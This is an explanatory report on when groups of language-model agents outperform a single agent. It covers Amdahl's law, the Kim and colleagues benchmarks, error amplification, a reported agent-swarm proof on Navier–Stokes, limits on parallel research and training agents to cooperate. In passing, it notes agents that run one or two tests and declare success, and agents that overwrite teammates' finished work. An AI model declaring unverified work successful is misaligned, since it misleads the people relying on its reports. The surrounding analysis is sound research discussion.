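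Discussion probably helps most when a right answer is easy to recognize once an agent has given it. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that repeatedly exchanged messages. On mathematics questions, agents with the right answer influenced the others most, and accuracy rose. On political statements, which have no right answer, opinions often drifted to the political right. The martingale argument assumes that agents with the right answer have no such extra influence, and the small models in Choi and colleagues' arithmetic test showed no sign of it. Discussion is therefore not guaranteed to improve accuracy even on mathematics questions, since the agents must also be able to tell a sound calculation from a faulty one.

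## When does dividing a task among agents beat giving it to one?

Agents can split a task so that each does a different part and someone combines the results, whereas in a vote or a discussion every agent works on the whole question. Splitting works best when the parts are separate and each needs only a little of the overall context. When every step depends on the one before, a group usually does worse than one agent. In the largest controlled study, dividing the work raised success on financial research from 35% to 63%, but lowered it on a planning game from 57% to between 17% and 35%. It is less clear how much of the gain would remain if the single agent had the same computing budget.

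### More room, less context

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers can get worse as that text grows. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that diagnoses a customer's technical problem and also needs the customer's order history. Each lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens to the text the agent must read, most of them irrelevant to the problem. A second agent could read the history instead and pass on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

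The drawback is that the second agent has to guess which details matter. If the fault comes from a part the customer bought two orders ago and the summary leaves that part out, the first agent won't know to ask about it. Losses accumulate over repeated handoffs, so a detail with a 95% chance of surviving each one has only an 81% chance of surviving four.

Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context it needs, not by the type of work. It may seem natural to have one agent plan a piece of software, another write it and a third test it, but all three need to know much the same things. In one of Anthropic's experiments with agents divided this way, they spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Researching Asian and European markets is easier to divide, because neither agent needs to know what the other has read. Checking finished work is also easy to hand over,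 since an agent can run a set of tests without knowing how anyone wrote the code. (It may still run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success.)

Anthropic uses this approach in its research system, which it described in June 2025. A lead agent splits a question into parts, several other agents search for answers at the same time, and each returns a condensed report. According to the newer guide, such systems have been substantially more accurate than single agents, but it gives no figure. It says groups typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 15 times from the 2025 description, but that figure may have a different baseline. Groups also often take longer overall, so Anthropic considers thoroughness the main benefit rather than speed.

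These are one company's observations, not a controlled test. Still, Anthropic's main advice is to start with a single agent, even though it sells tokens and groups of agents usually use more of them. It has seen developers spend months building elaborate groups, only to find that better instructions for one agent worked equally well.

### How much faster can a group be?

Engineers who connect many computers face a similar problem, and they have a formula for the best possible speed-up. Suppose that $n$ agents can share a fraction $f$ of a job equally, and that one agent has to do the rest in sequence. If the whole job takes one agent an hour, it takes the group $(1-f) + f/n$ hours. The speed-up is therefore

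$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

This is Amdahl's law. With $f = 0.9$, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than 10 times as fast, because the sequential tenth of the job still takes six minutes.

| Share of the job that agents can divide | 5 agents | 10 agents | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |

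The law leaves out coordination time. If $f = 0.9$ and each agent after the first adds 2% of the original hour in coordination, the speed-up peaks at 2.9 with seven agents and falls to 1.9 with twenty.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had twenty programming subtasks that together made up a mathematics library, a data analysis or a drawing. The researchers varied how many subtasks depended on earlier ones, to match the three rows of the table.

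In the first experiment, the subtasks were assigned to agents in advance. Teams gained the most speed on the jobs that were easiest to divide, as the law predicts, but fell well short of the limit on them. Teams of Claude agents came closest, and their shortfall could have been due to chance. On the most sequential jobs, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast.

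In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished work, and started subtasks before anyone had done the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests along the way rose from 4 to 19. One advantage was that fast agents could pick up what slow ones had not finished, so agents spent less time waiting for the slowest member than they did with fixed assignments.

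Mieczkowski and colleagues did not match compute, but they reported what each team spent. Their results cover speed, failed tests and cost, but not whether a team can solve a problem that one agent cannot.

### Six kinds of task

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest test of that question. It is the journal version of the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which is the only source for some of the details below. The researchers compared a single agent with the four arrangements described earlier: independent agents, a central orchestrator, all-to-all discussion, and a hybrid of the last two. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Groups usually had three agents, plus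 an orchestrator where the arrangement called for one.

The table gives the average success rate in percent. A few of the figures for independent groups are calculated from rounded percentage changes.

| Task | Single agent | Best arrangement of a group | Worst arrangement of a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (orchestrator) | 55 (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (all-to-all) | 21 (independent) |
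| Office work | 62.9 | 66.4 (all-to-all) | 56 (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (orchestrator) |

Every group arrangement did better than the single agent on financial analysis and worse on planning. On the other four tasks, the best group scored within 4 points of the single agent. Across all tasks and arrangements, the average change from using a group was −0.3%.

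Kim and colleagues examined records of what the agents did to find out why the two extreme cases differ. One planning task was to make a diorite wall in Minecraft, which requires placing six blocks of diorite, a type of stone, in the right pattern. A single agent took three steps to look up the recipe, move the blocks into place and craft the wall. A group with an orchestrator divided the task into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, though looking it up takes a single step. Another checked what materials were available, though every agent could already see them. The third crafted the wall, which was the only job that needed doing. The agents then had to exchange messages about these jobs.

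In a financial task about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then the company's official filings, and then spent five more steps following one lead after another without covering enough of the topic. In the group, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations. None needed to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

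These records plausibly explain the results, but they are only two examples that the researchers chose. The orchestrator in the first case also divided the work badly. A better orchestrator might have given the whole job to one agent, and the group would then have done about as well as a single agent.

#### Was the comparison fair?

The compute budgets in the preprint by Kim and colleagues appear to have differed between single agents and groups, although the journal abstract describes them as constant. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a group with an orchestrator could run its three workers for up to three steps each in every one of five rounds, or up to 45 steps in total.

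The preprint's efficiency figures also contradict its claim that all arrangements were matched for total reasoning tokens. Single agents and groups with an orchestrator had almost the same average success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the groups had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

The groups' larger budget makes their losses on planning more convincing, since they failed despite it, but makes their gain on financial analysis less convincing. A single agent might close much of the gap in financial analysis if it had 45 steps and was told to research news, filings and operations in turn. Raising the step limit alone might not help, because single agents usually stopped before their tenth step.

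### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would tell developers when a group is worth trying. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the success rate from the language model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the task, and several measures of coordination. Setting the smaller terms aside, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

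$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents should help, and above it they should do harm. This is plausible because an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves less room for improvement, while coordination costs as much as ever.

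The researchers tested the rule on eight models, using the software and command-line benchmarks, and it was right in 15 of 16 cases (94%). The published scores fit this count if the rule only had to predict whether the best of the four group arrangements would beat the single agent. On that reading, the one exception is GPT-5, which fixed 65% of the software problems alone and 70% in an all-to-all group. But a developer has to choose an arrangement before seeing the results. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four groups instead, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases.

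Each of these scores comes from only 20 problems, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Small samples also make the rule look better than it is, because some of the pattern would appear even if groups made no difference. Groups will tend to beat a single agent of the same model that scored low through bad luck, and fall short of one that scored high through good luck. Luck probably can't explain all of the pattern, because the single agents' scores on the software problems ranged from 5% to 75%.

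The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the journal abstract suggests. Kim and colleagues call the single agent's score the most robust predictor of whether coordination helps. The threshold depends on a coefficient of −0.236, which describes how the effect of adding agents changes with that score. In the preprint, this coefficient is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) after they correct for having only six benchmarks. The finding that remains significant is that all arrangements score higher on tasks where single agents score higher, which just means that some tasks are easier for every arrangement.

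The other coefficient, 0.040, is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. That alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average score to 0.66 above it.

The averages also include exceptions. On office work, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, well above the threshold, but all-to-all groups still did slightly better. Groups with an orchestrator did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, even though single agents were well below the threshold there.

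#### How well does the statistical model predict?

The full model has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among combinations it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring coordination improves the predictions very little. An earlier version, which Kim and colleagues summarized in January 2026, had an $R^2$ of 0.513 on 180 combinations from four benchmarks. The fit worsened when they added the other two benchmarks.

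The model is better at predicting which arrangement will do best. It was right for 87% of the combinations held out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it, and according to the preprint, predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark is much harder. On web research with three newer language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), the model predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, but another arrangement did better in each case.

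All three newer models gained from working in groups. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 36% to 50%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%, and GPT-5.2's from 45% to 48%. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they would probably score above the threshold on several of these benchmarks. Groups can still be useful, because developers can give stronger agents harder tasks, on which they again fail most of the time. The journal article describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right. The threshold is a reason to test a single agent first, and to expect less from a group if that agent already does well.

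Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine agents. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more, as in the example with coordination overhead. Groups of thousands are far outside the range of this evidence.

### Do mistakes spread through a group?

In the study, independent groups "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for all-to-all groups, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator. Google's summary describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

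Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average. Independent groups failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often, so the earlier figures cannot mean that these groups gave wrong answers 17 times as often. Groups with an orchestrator failed 53.7% of the time, practically the same as a single agent.

The larger numbers come from what Kim and colleagues call a trace-level measure, which estimates, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent agents scored highest on this measure, which is hard to explain because they send each other no messages and the study attributes no coordination failures to them. The measure had no significant effect on success by itself, though its effect seemed to depend on the single agent's score.

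Groups whose agents worked independently still did worst on five of the six benchmarks. These groups merged their outputs without comparing them, so the results are evidence against combining work without checking it, not against independent work itself.

Error rates broken down by type of mistake are more informative. The table gives them in percent, with a dash where the preprint gives no figure.

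| Type of mistake | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrator | All-to-all | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 | – |
| Accumulated calculation errors | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| Forgetting something already established | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | – |
| Failure of coordination | – | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 |

Groups with an orchestrator forgot less than single agents did, even though dividing work loses context, perhaps because the orchestrator had to combine all the findings. An orchestrator that receives every result is also an obvious place for human oversight. Hybrid groups had the most complicated communication rules and by far the most coordination failures.

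Kim and colleagues built their categories on earlier work by Cemri and colleagues, who in 2025 identified 14 ways groups of agents fail. These failures fall into three categories: faulty specifications of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. Most of the problems described so far fit this scheme. Giving an agent a pointless job, such as checking materials that everyone can see, is arguably a faulty specification. Overwriting a teammate's file is misalignment between agents, and declaring success after one or two tests is a failure to verify. A stronger model might make all of these mistakes less often, but only the last is a mistake that a single agent could make in quite the same way.

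### Longer tasks and broader tasks

In *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that longer chains of steps favor groups, which is surprising if sequential tasks are bad for groups. They describe a task by its depth $d$, the number of steps in sequence, and its width $w$, the number of different skills each step requires. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability $q$, it completes a step with probability $s = q^w$ and the whole task with probability $s^d$.

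Now suppose that $N$ agents attempt every step, and that whenever at least one of them succeeds, the group picks the right result with probability $r$. The group then completes the task with probability

$$\Bigl(r\,\bigl[1-(1-s)^N\bigr]\Bigr)^d$$

(This is the version in the proofs by Tang and colleagues. Their definition applies $r$ only once, at the end, which is more generous to the group.)

For example, suppose each step takes two skills, and an agent gets each skill right 90% of the time. It then completes 81% of steps. The table compares this agent with a group of three, for two values of $r$.

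| Number of steps | One agent | Group, $r = 0.9$ | Group, $r = 0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 34.9% | 57.1% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 32.5% | 10.0% |

A group that picks well gains a larger relative advantage over one agent as the task gets longer. Tang and colleagues prove that this advantage grows without limit as depth increases, but only up to a point as width increases. Their proof covers only cases in which the group is already better. In this example, a group that picks the right result less than about 81.6% of the time does worse than one agent at every step, so its relative disadvantage grows as the task gets longer.

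This largely resolves the apparent conflict with the planning results. Each agent in this model attempts every step instead of taking a share of the task, so the others can make up for a mistake. In the Minecraft groups, the orchestrator split a short chain of steps among different agents, which added handoffs but no second attempts.

Tang and colleagues tested their account with groups that discussed a problem and then had another agent summarize the answer. All agents were copies of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. On 900 arithmetic problems and 2,500 writing tasks, the groups' advantage over a single agent grew with depth and width, but more with depth. Each writing task required an essay with a set number of sentences and keywords. Groups and single agents wrote essays of similar quality, but single agents more often left out a keyword or broke another rule.

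The researchers did not match compute between the groups and the single agent. Each group had four to six agents, including the one that summarized, while the single agent had one attempt. A single agent that reread its own essay to look for missing keywords might have gained as much as the groups did.

### Can small agents replace a large one?

A developer could also spend the budget on a larger model instead of on more agents. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each group, a small model acted as orchestrator and sent work to one small assistant that searched the web, one that ran code and one that read files. The single agents used the same tools directly. The table gives accuracy in percent when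 the orchestrator or single agent reasoned step by step before acting.

| | GAIA (research with tools) | GPQA (science) | AIME (mathematics) | MuSiQue (chains of facts) | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One small agent | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Group of small agents | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| One large agent | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

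The group beat the large agent only on mathematics, tied on GAIA and did slightly worse on the other three. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* claims in its conference abstract that small groups "consistently outperform" much larger single agents, but these results do not support that. The scores imply that the mathematics test had 60 problems, so the group's lead there was only about six problems.

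The group did better in the comparison with one small agent, scoring higher on all five tests. The researchers did not match compute here either, but the difference probably favored the single agent. With step-by-step reasoning, it used about 19,500 tokens per question, while the groups used between 9,100 and 11,700. In Anthropic's experience, by contrast, groups use several times as many tokens as a single agent.

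The groups saved tokens because their orchestrator worked from a short, organized record of earlier results, while the single agent reread its entire history at every step. Żywot and colleagues gave this record only to the groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether dividing the work helped or whether the record did. A single agent that kept such a record might do equally well.

#### Where to put the stronger model

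Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator matters much more than its assistants. When a small orchestrator reasoned step by step, the group scored 23.0% on GAIA with either tiny (1.7 billion parameters) or small assistants, and 23.6% with large ones. Letting the assistants reason step by step made them slower and rarely helped.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research. They paired a strong and a weak model from each of three companies and tried each model as the orchestrator. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator scored 2 to 5 points higher than weak workers under a strong one. With 100 questions, each of these differences could easily be due to chance.

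The kind of work may explain part of the disagreement. The assistants in the first study mostly ran searches or code that the orchestrator had asked for, which a tiny model can do. The workers in the second study had to browse on their own for several steps and judge what they found. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, suggests that the choice of model can matter in both roles. Replacing Llama 4 Maverick workers with stronger Claude workers raised the score whether Llama or Claude was the orchestrator. With Claude workers, the group solved 16.2% of tasks under the Llama orchestrator and 29.3% under the Claude one.

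## Can large or jointly trained groups solve what no single agent can?

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody has reported whether one agent, or a hundred, could have solved it with the same total computation, so we don't know how much the group added. Some smaller experiments compare agents that communicate with agents that work separately. In one, three agents that shared their findings did as well as 13 that didn't. Training can also teach agents to share findings.

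### Ten thousand attempts

A large group can simply make many attempts at the whole problem and keep any that works. If $k$ independent attempts each succeed with probability $p$, the formula for the at-least-one-correct bound gives the chance that at least one succeeds:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, 10,000 attempts will include at least one success more than 99.99% of the time, but a test of 100 attempts will show none about 90% of the time.

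The group also needs a very reliable verifier. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In ten thousand attempts, about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones pass the check, so only 9% of accepted answers are right. Adding agents doesn't improve that percentage. Mathematics suits large groups because a program can check a formal proof almost without error.

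Repeated attempts may also all fail on the same problems. A model with an average success rate of 0.1% could have a 1% chance on each of a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest. Ten thousand attempts at each problem would then solve 10% of them, and increasing that to a million would not solve any more.

If $p$ is zero, repetition is useless, but in practice zero is hard to tell from a very small number. With a success rate of 0.03%, 10,000 attempts in a row would still all fail 5% of the time.

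The formula assumes that the agents work separately. Agents that communicate can also continue from one another's partial results, as the relay teams do in Hong and Page's model.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's agents proved that such a breakdown can happen. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer, thinner and faster while its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement permits. Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), said that if the proof held up, it was by far the most important one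 an AI model had found.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on September 1, using an unreleased model still in training. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, search a stored copy of the internet and run code. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

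OpenAI also gave its agents easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. The company's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine the most useful insights from each group into new prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

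A group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, an older model, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This meant people could trust the result before they understood the proof.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly one message per 48,000 tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

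OpenAI doesn't report running this problem with one agent, a smaller group, or the same number of agents without messages, so factors other than the group could explain the success. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the run used an enormous amount of computation, the prompts contained the Euler solution, and people decided where to concentrate the effort. The messages and pooled insights may have been essential, but OpenAI doesn't say what the insights were or how the successful group used them.

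The Euler result suggests that a much smaller group using this model can make substantial progress, though on a different problem. A fairer test would run 10,000 agents that can't communicate, using the same model and starting with the same Euler solution. Another would run 100 agents under the same conditions for a hundred times as long, or about a year. A single agent would need about a century to do as much work as 10,000 agents do in 88 hours. Having many agents therefore clearly mattered for getting the proof within a week, whether or not they helped one another.

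Credit for the result is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies seeing their work before it was released and acknowledges that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. But it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

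### More speed or harder problems?

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents are useful mainly for speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but each additional agent helps less and less with solving harder problems, and the gains may stop entirely.

Naam challenges what forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" commonly assume about the gains from adding agents. In these forecasts, AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. To compare the gains measured in experiments with those the forecasts assume, Naam scales each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. The measured gains are already far lower than the assumed ones at 100 agents, and orders of magnitude lower when extrapolated to a billion. That is a very long extrapolation, and Naam admits to having less experimental data than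 one would like.

Naam also points to OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This is a sign of diminishing returns, though it concerns how much work gets done rather than how hard a problem the agents can solve. Experiments also need chips and time, which extra agents don't provide.

Simple arithmetic shows why the returns might be so poor. Suppose a problem takes many sequential steps, an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and a verifier can check only the final answer. The table gives the longest problem a group of separate agents has a 50% chance of solving.

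| Number of agents | Steps (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 100 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 million | 135 |
| 1 billion | 200 |

Beyond the first ten separate agents, each tenfold increase in their number adds only about 22 steps to the length of problem they can solve. But if the agents can check every step and all continue from the first correct one found, three agents have a 99.9% chance of completing each step. That gives them an even chance of solving a problem of about 690 steps, far longer than a billion separate agents could manage. Success depends most on whether the agents can recognize and share good partial results.

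This doesn't refute Naam, because a single agent that tried each step up to three times would do just as well, only more slowly. Good steps are also often hard to recognize in real research, since a lemma can be correct without helping to prove the theorem.

#### Three agents that match thirteen

The best evidence against steep diminishing returns from adding agents comes from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They tested identical agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to figure out how unfamiliar games work. The agents had no assigned roles or orchestrator, and shared their evidence in a common workspace. Three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 agents working separately, and five solved as many as 33. Each agent in the team of five was therefore worth 6.6 separate agents, compared with 4.3 in the team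 of three.

These multipliers may overstate the gain. Adding separate agents eventually helps so little that it can take many more to solve a few more games, so a team that matches 33 of them may score only slightly higher than one that matches 13. The teams also needed enough computation to get past an initial period in which coordination hurt more than it helped.

The communicating agents also solved one game that no single-agent trial had solved. This result addresses the section's question about as directly as any experiment here. But it is only one game, and single agents might solve it rarely rather than never. A game that an agent solves 2% of the time would go unsolved in about half of all sets of 33 trials. Games also give clear feedback, and Park and colleagues leave open whether communication helps as much when feedback is rare, noisy or a matter of opinion.

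Others argue that because humans together solve problems beyond any individual, societies of agents should become superintelligent too. Petter Holme's *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) describes this argument, which Holme considers part of the AI industry's narrative. The analogy has some force, since mathematicians do build on one another's work. But people bring different training and experience to a problem, whereas ten thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits.

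Naam proposes to test the argument with newly released data from Anthropic and predicts the results. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, found it persuasive but wasn't sure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving so quickly, with or without swarms.

#### Limits to parallel research

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues more generally, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second team that makes the same discovery as the first does not produce a second discovery.

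Trammell gives the example of a factory that wants to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because somebody has to think of improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. Standard growth models leave out the time these steps take. In these models, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

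Trammell would add what he calls parallelization technology, which means anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as better simulators or software for coordinating agents. If $R$ is the amount of research effort available and $P$ is the amount that current tools can put to use, the effective amount is

$$\min(R, P)$$

If a company has a million AI researchers but its tools can support only 10,000 of them, another million will add nothing until the tools improve.

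$P$ is limited for two main reasons. First, some computations have to wait for earlier ones, like the sequential part of a job in Amdahl's law. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a training run in which each step depends on the last. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work. If 100 agents each pick at random from 100 equally promising ideas, they will try only about 63 different ones, and agents with the same tastes will try fewer. Trammell points out that the biases of today's models are highly correlated across copies. A hundred copies of Einstein, for example, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together.

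What happens once AI does all AI research then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of effective research effort grows, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

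Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies, but still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know. Developers could eventually train copies whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do. Each copy could also get smarter, which helps even if the number of useful copies doesn't grow.

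Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents one well-defined research problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, for a fixed period. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. It would be worth keeping total computation fixed too, to show whether the group could solve anything that one agent couldn't.

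### Training agents to cooperate

In most experiments so far, people designed the group and wrote instructions for its members. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will instead train agents to decide for themselves how many helpers to start, how to split the work and what to tell each other. It compares this to how users once had to tell models to "think step by step", until developers trained models to reason without the reminder.

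Epoch AI bases part of its case on Anthropic's research system, which scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's own tests. It acknowledges that much of the improvement in such systems comes from using more tokens. Anthropic's system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. The often-quoted figure of 15 times compares the system with an ordinary chat. Epoch AI concedes that large gains require tasks whose parts share little context, but believes most economically important tasks are like this. The planning and software results in the previous section make that less certain.

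Agents can still learn to work together better. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a request and getting back a result, but they struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

The theoretical paper *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* proves that training several agents can take fewer examples than training one when the parts of a task are independent, and that the benefit shrinks when the parts depend on one another. Suppose a task calls for two decisions with ten options each. If the decisions are independent, two agents can learn them separately, with 20 options to explore between them. If the right choice for one depends on the other, they may have to explore all 100 combinations. A developer can still split dependent decisions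 between agents, but may then be training them for a slightly different task from the real one. These results cover how many examples training takes, not what a group can do once trained.

#### Learning to share numbers

Some companies already build swarms of agents into their products. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, cite Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which splits a task among parallel agents to get the answer sooner. Their own experiment tests whether agents can learn to organize themselves without a leader, fixed roles or a set order of speaking. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send and read messages.

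Jha and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. They trained teams of four copies of a small model, and gave each team a single reward. It is zero if no member finds the right answer, and otherwise

$$1 - 0.25\,u$$

where $u$ is the share of its token allowance that the team used. For each problem, eight teams tried separately. Training then reinforced everything that members of the better teams had written, without working out which member deserved the credit.

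In one task, each agent receives a private number between 1 and 99, and some member has to submit all the numbers in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for agents trained to imitate successful teams and 13% for agents rewarded only for their own answers. An agent's number is useful only to its teammates, so agents rewarded individually learned to wait for the others to share first, and many never sent their numbers. Under the shared reward, about 80% of teams ended up with every agent announcing its number exactly once.

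This task gets harder as the group grows. If each number reaches a given agent correctly with probability $q$, that agent has the complete list with probability $q^{N-1}$ in a group of $N$. With $q = 0.9$, this is 73% for four agents and 21% for sixteen. At eight agents, the teams trained with four still did far better than the alternatives, succeeding more than twenty times as often as teams trained by imitation. All the teams struggled at sixteen.

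The American company Hugging Face reproduced this task in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) for about 50 dollars. Over 75 rounds of training, the success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3%, while the number of tokens per attempt fell by more than a third. *TRL* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, compares training with repeated attempts. An untrained team given eight tries at each problem succeeded 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens, while the trained team needed only about 8,000. By the repeated-attempts formula, eight tries at 6.6% each would succeed at least once about 42% of the time, so the extra tries helped the untrained team roughly as much as luck alone would predict.

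Neither experiment shows that a group can beat a single agent on this task, because an agent with all the numbers can easily do it alone, as in the three-digit puzzle. Hugging Face plans to compare teams and single agents on equal budgets in later posts, using tasks that one agent can do alone, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究：20美元，让多智能体协同任务成功率大涨11倍* (2026).

#### Searching a maze together

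Jha and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison with their other task. Agents search a branching maze of 391 rooms for an exit at the end of one of 27 paths. An exhaustive search takes up to 780 moves, usually more than a single agent can make. Any agent can find the exit alone with luck, but all of them see the doors in the same order, so agents working separately tend to search the same branches.

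Communicating agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished. Teams without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door at the first junction, while communicating teams did about equally well wherever the exit was. Turning off messages reduced four-agent teams' performance by 19 percentage points.

The main comparison was with agents trained to search alone, with the same amount of training and the same token allowance per agent. With four agents on each side, the communicating team's lead could have been due to chance. With six, the lead was about seven points and statistically significant. Four communicating agents nearly matched six separate ones, and six nearly matched eight. In the largest groups, separate agents found the exit almost every time, so communication mostly reduced the number of agents needed.

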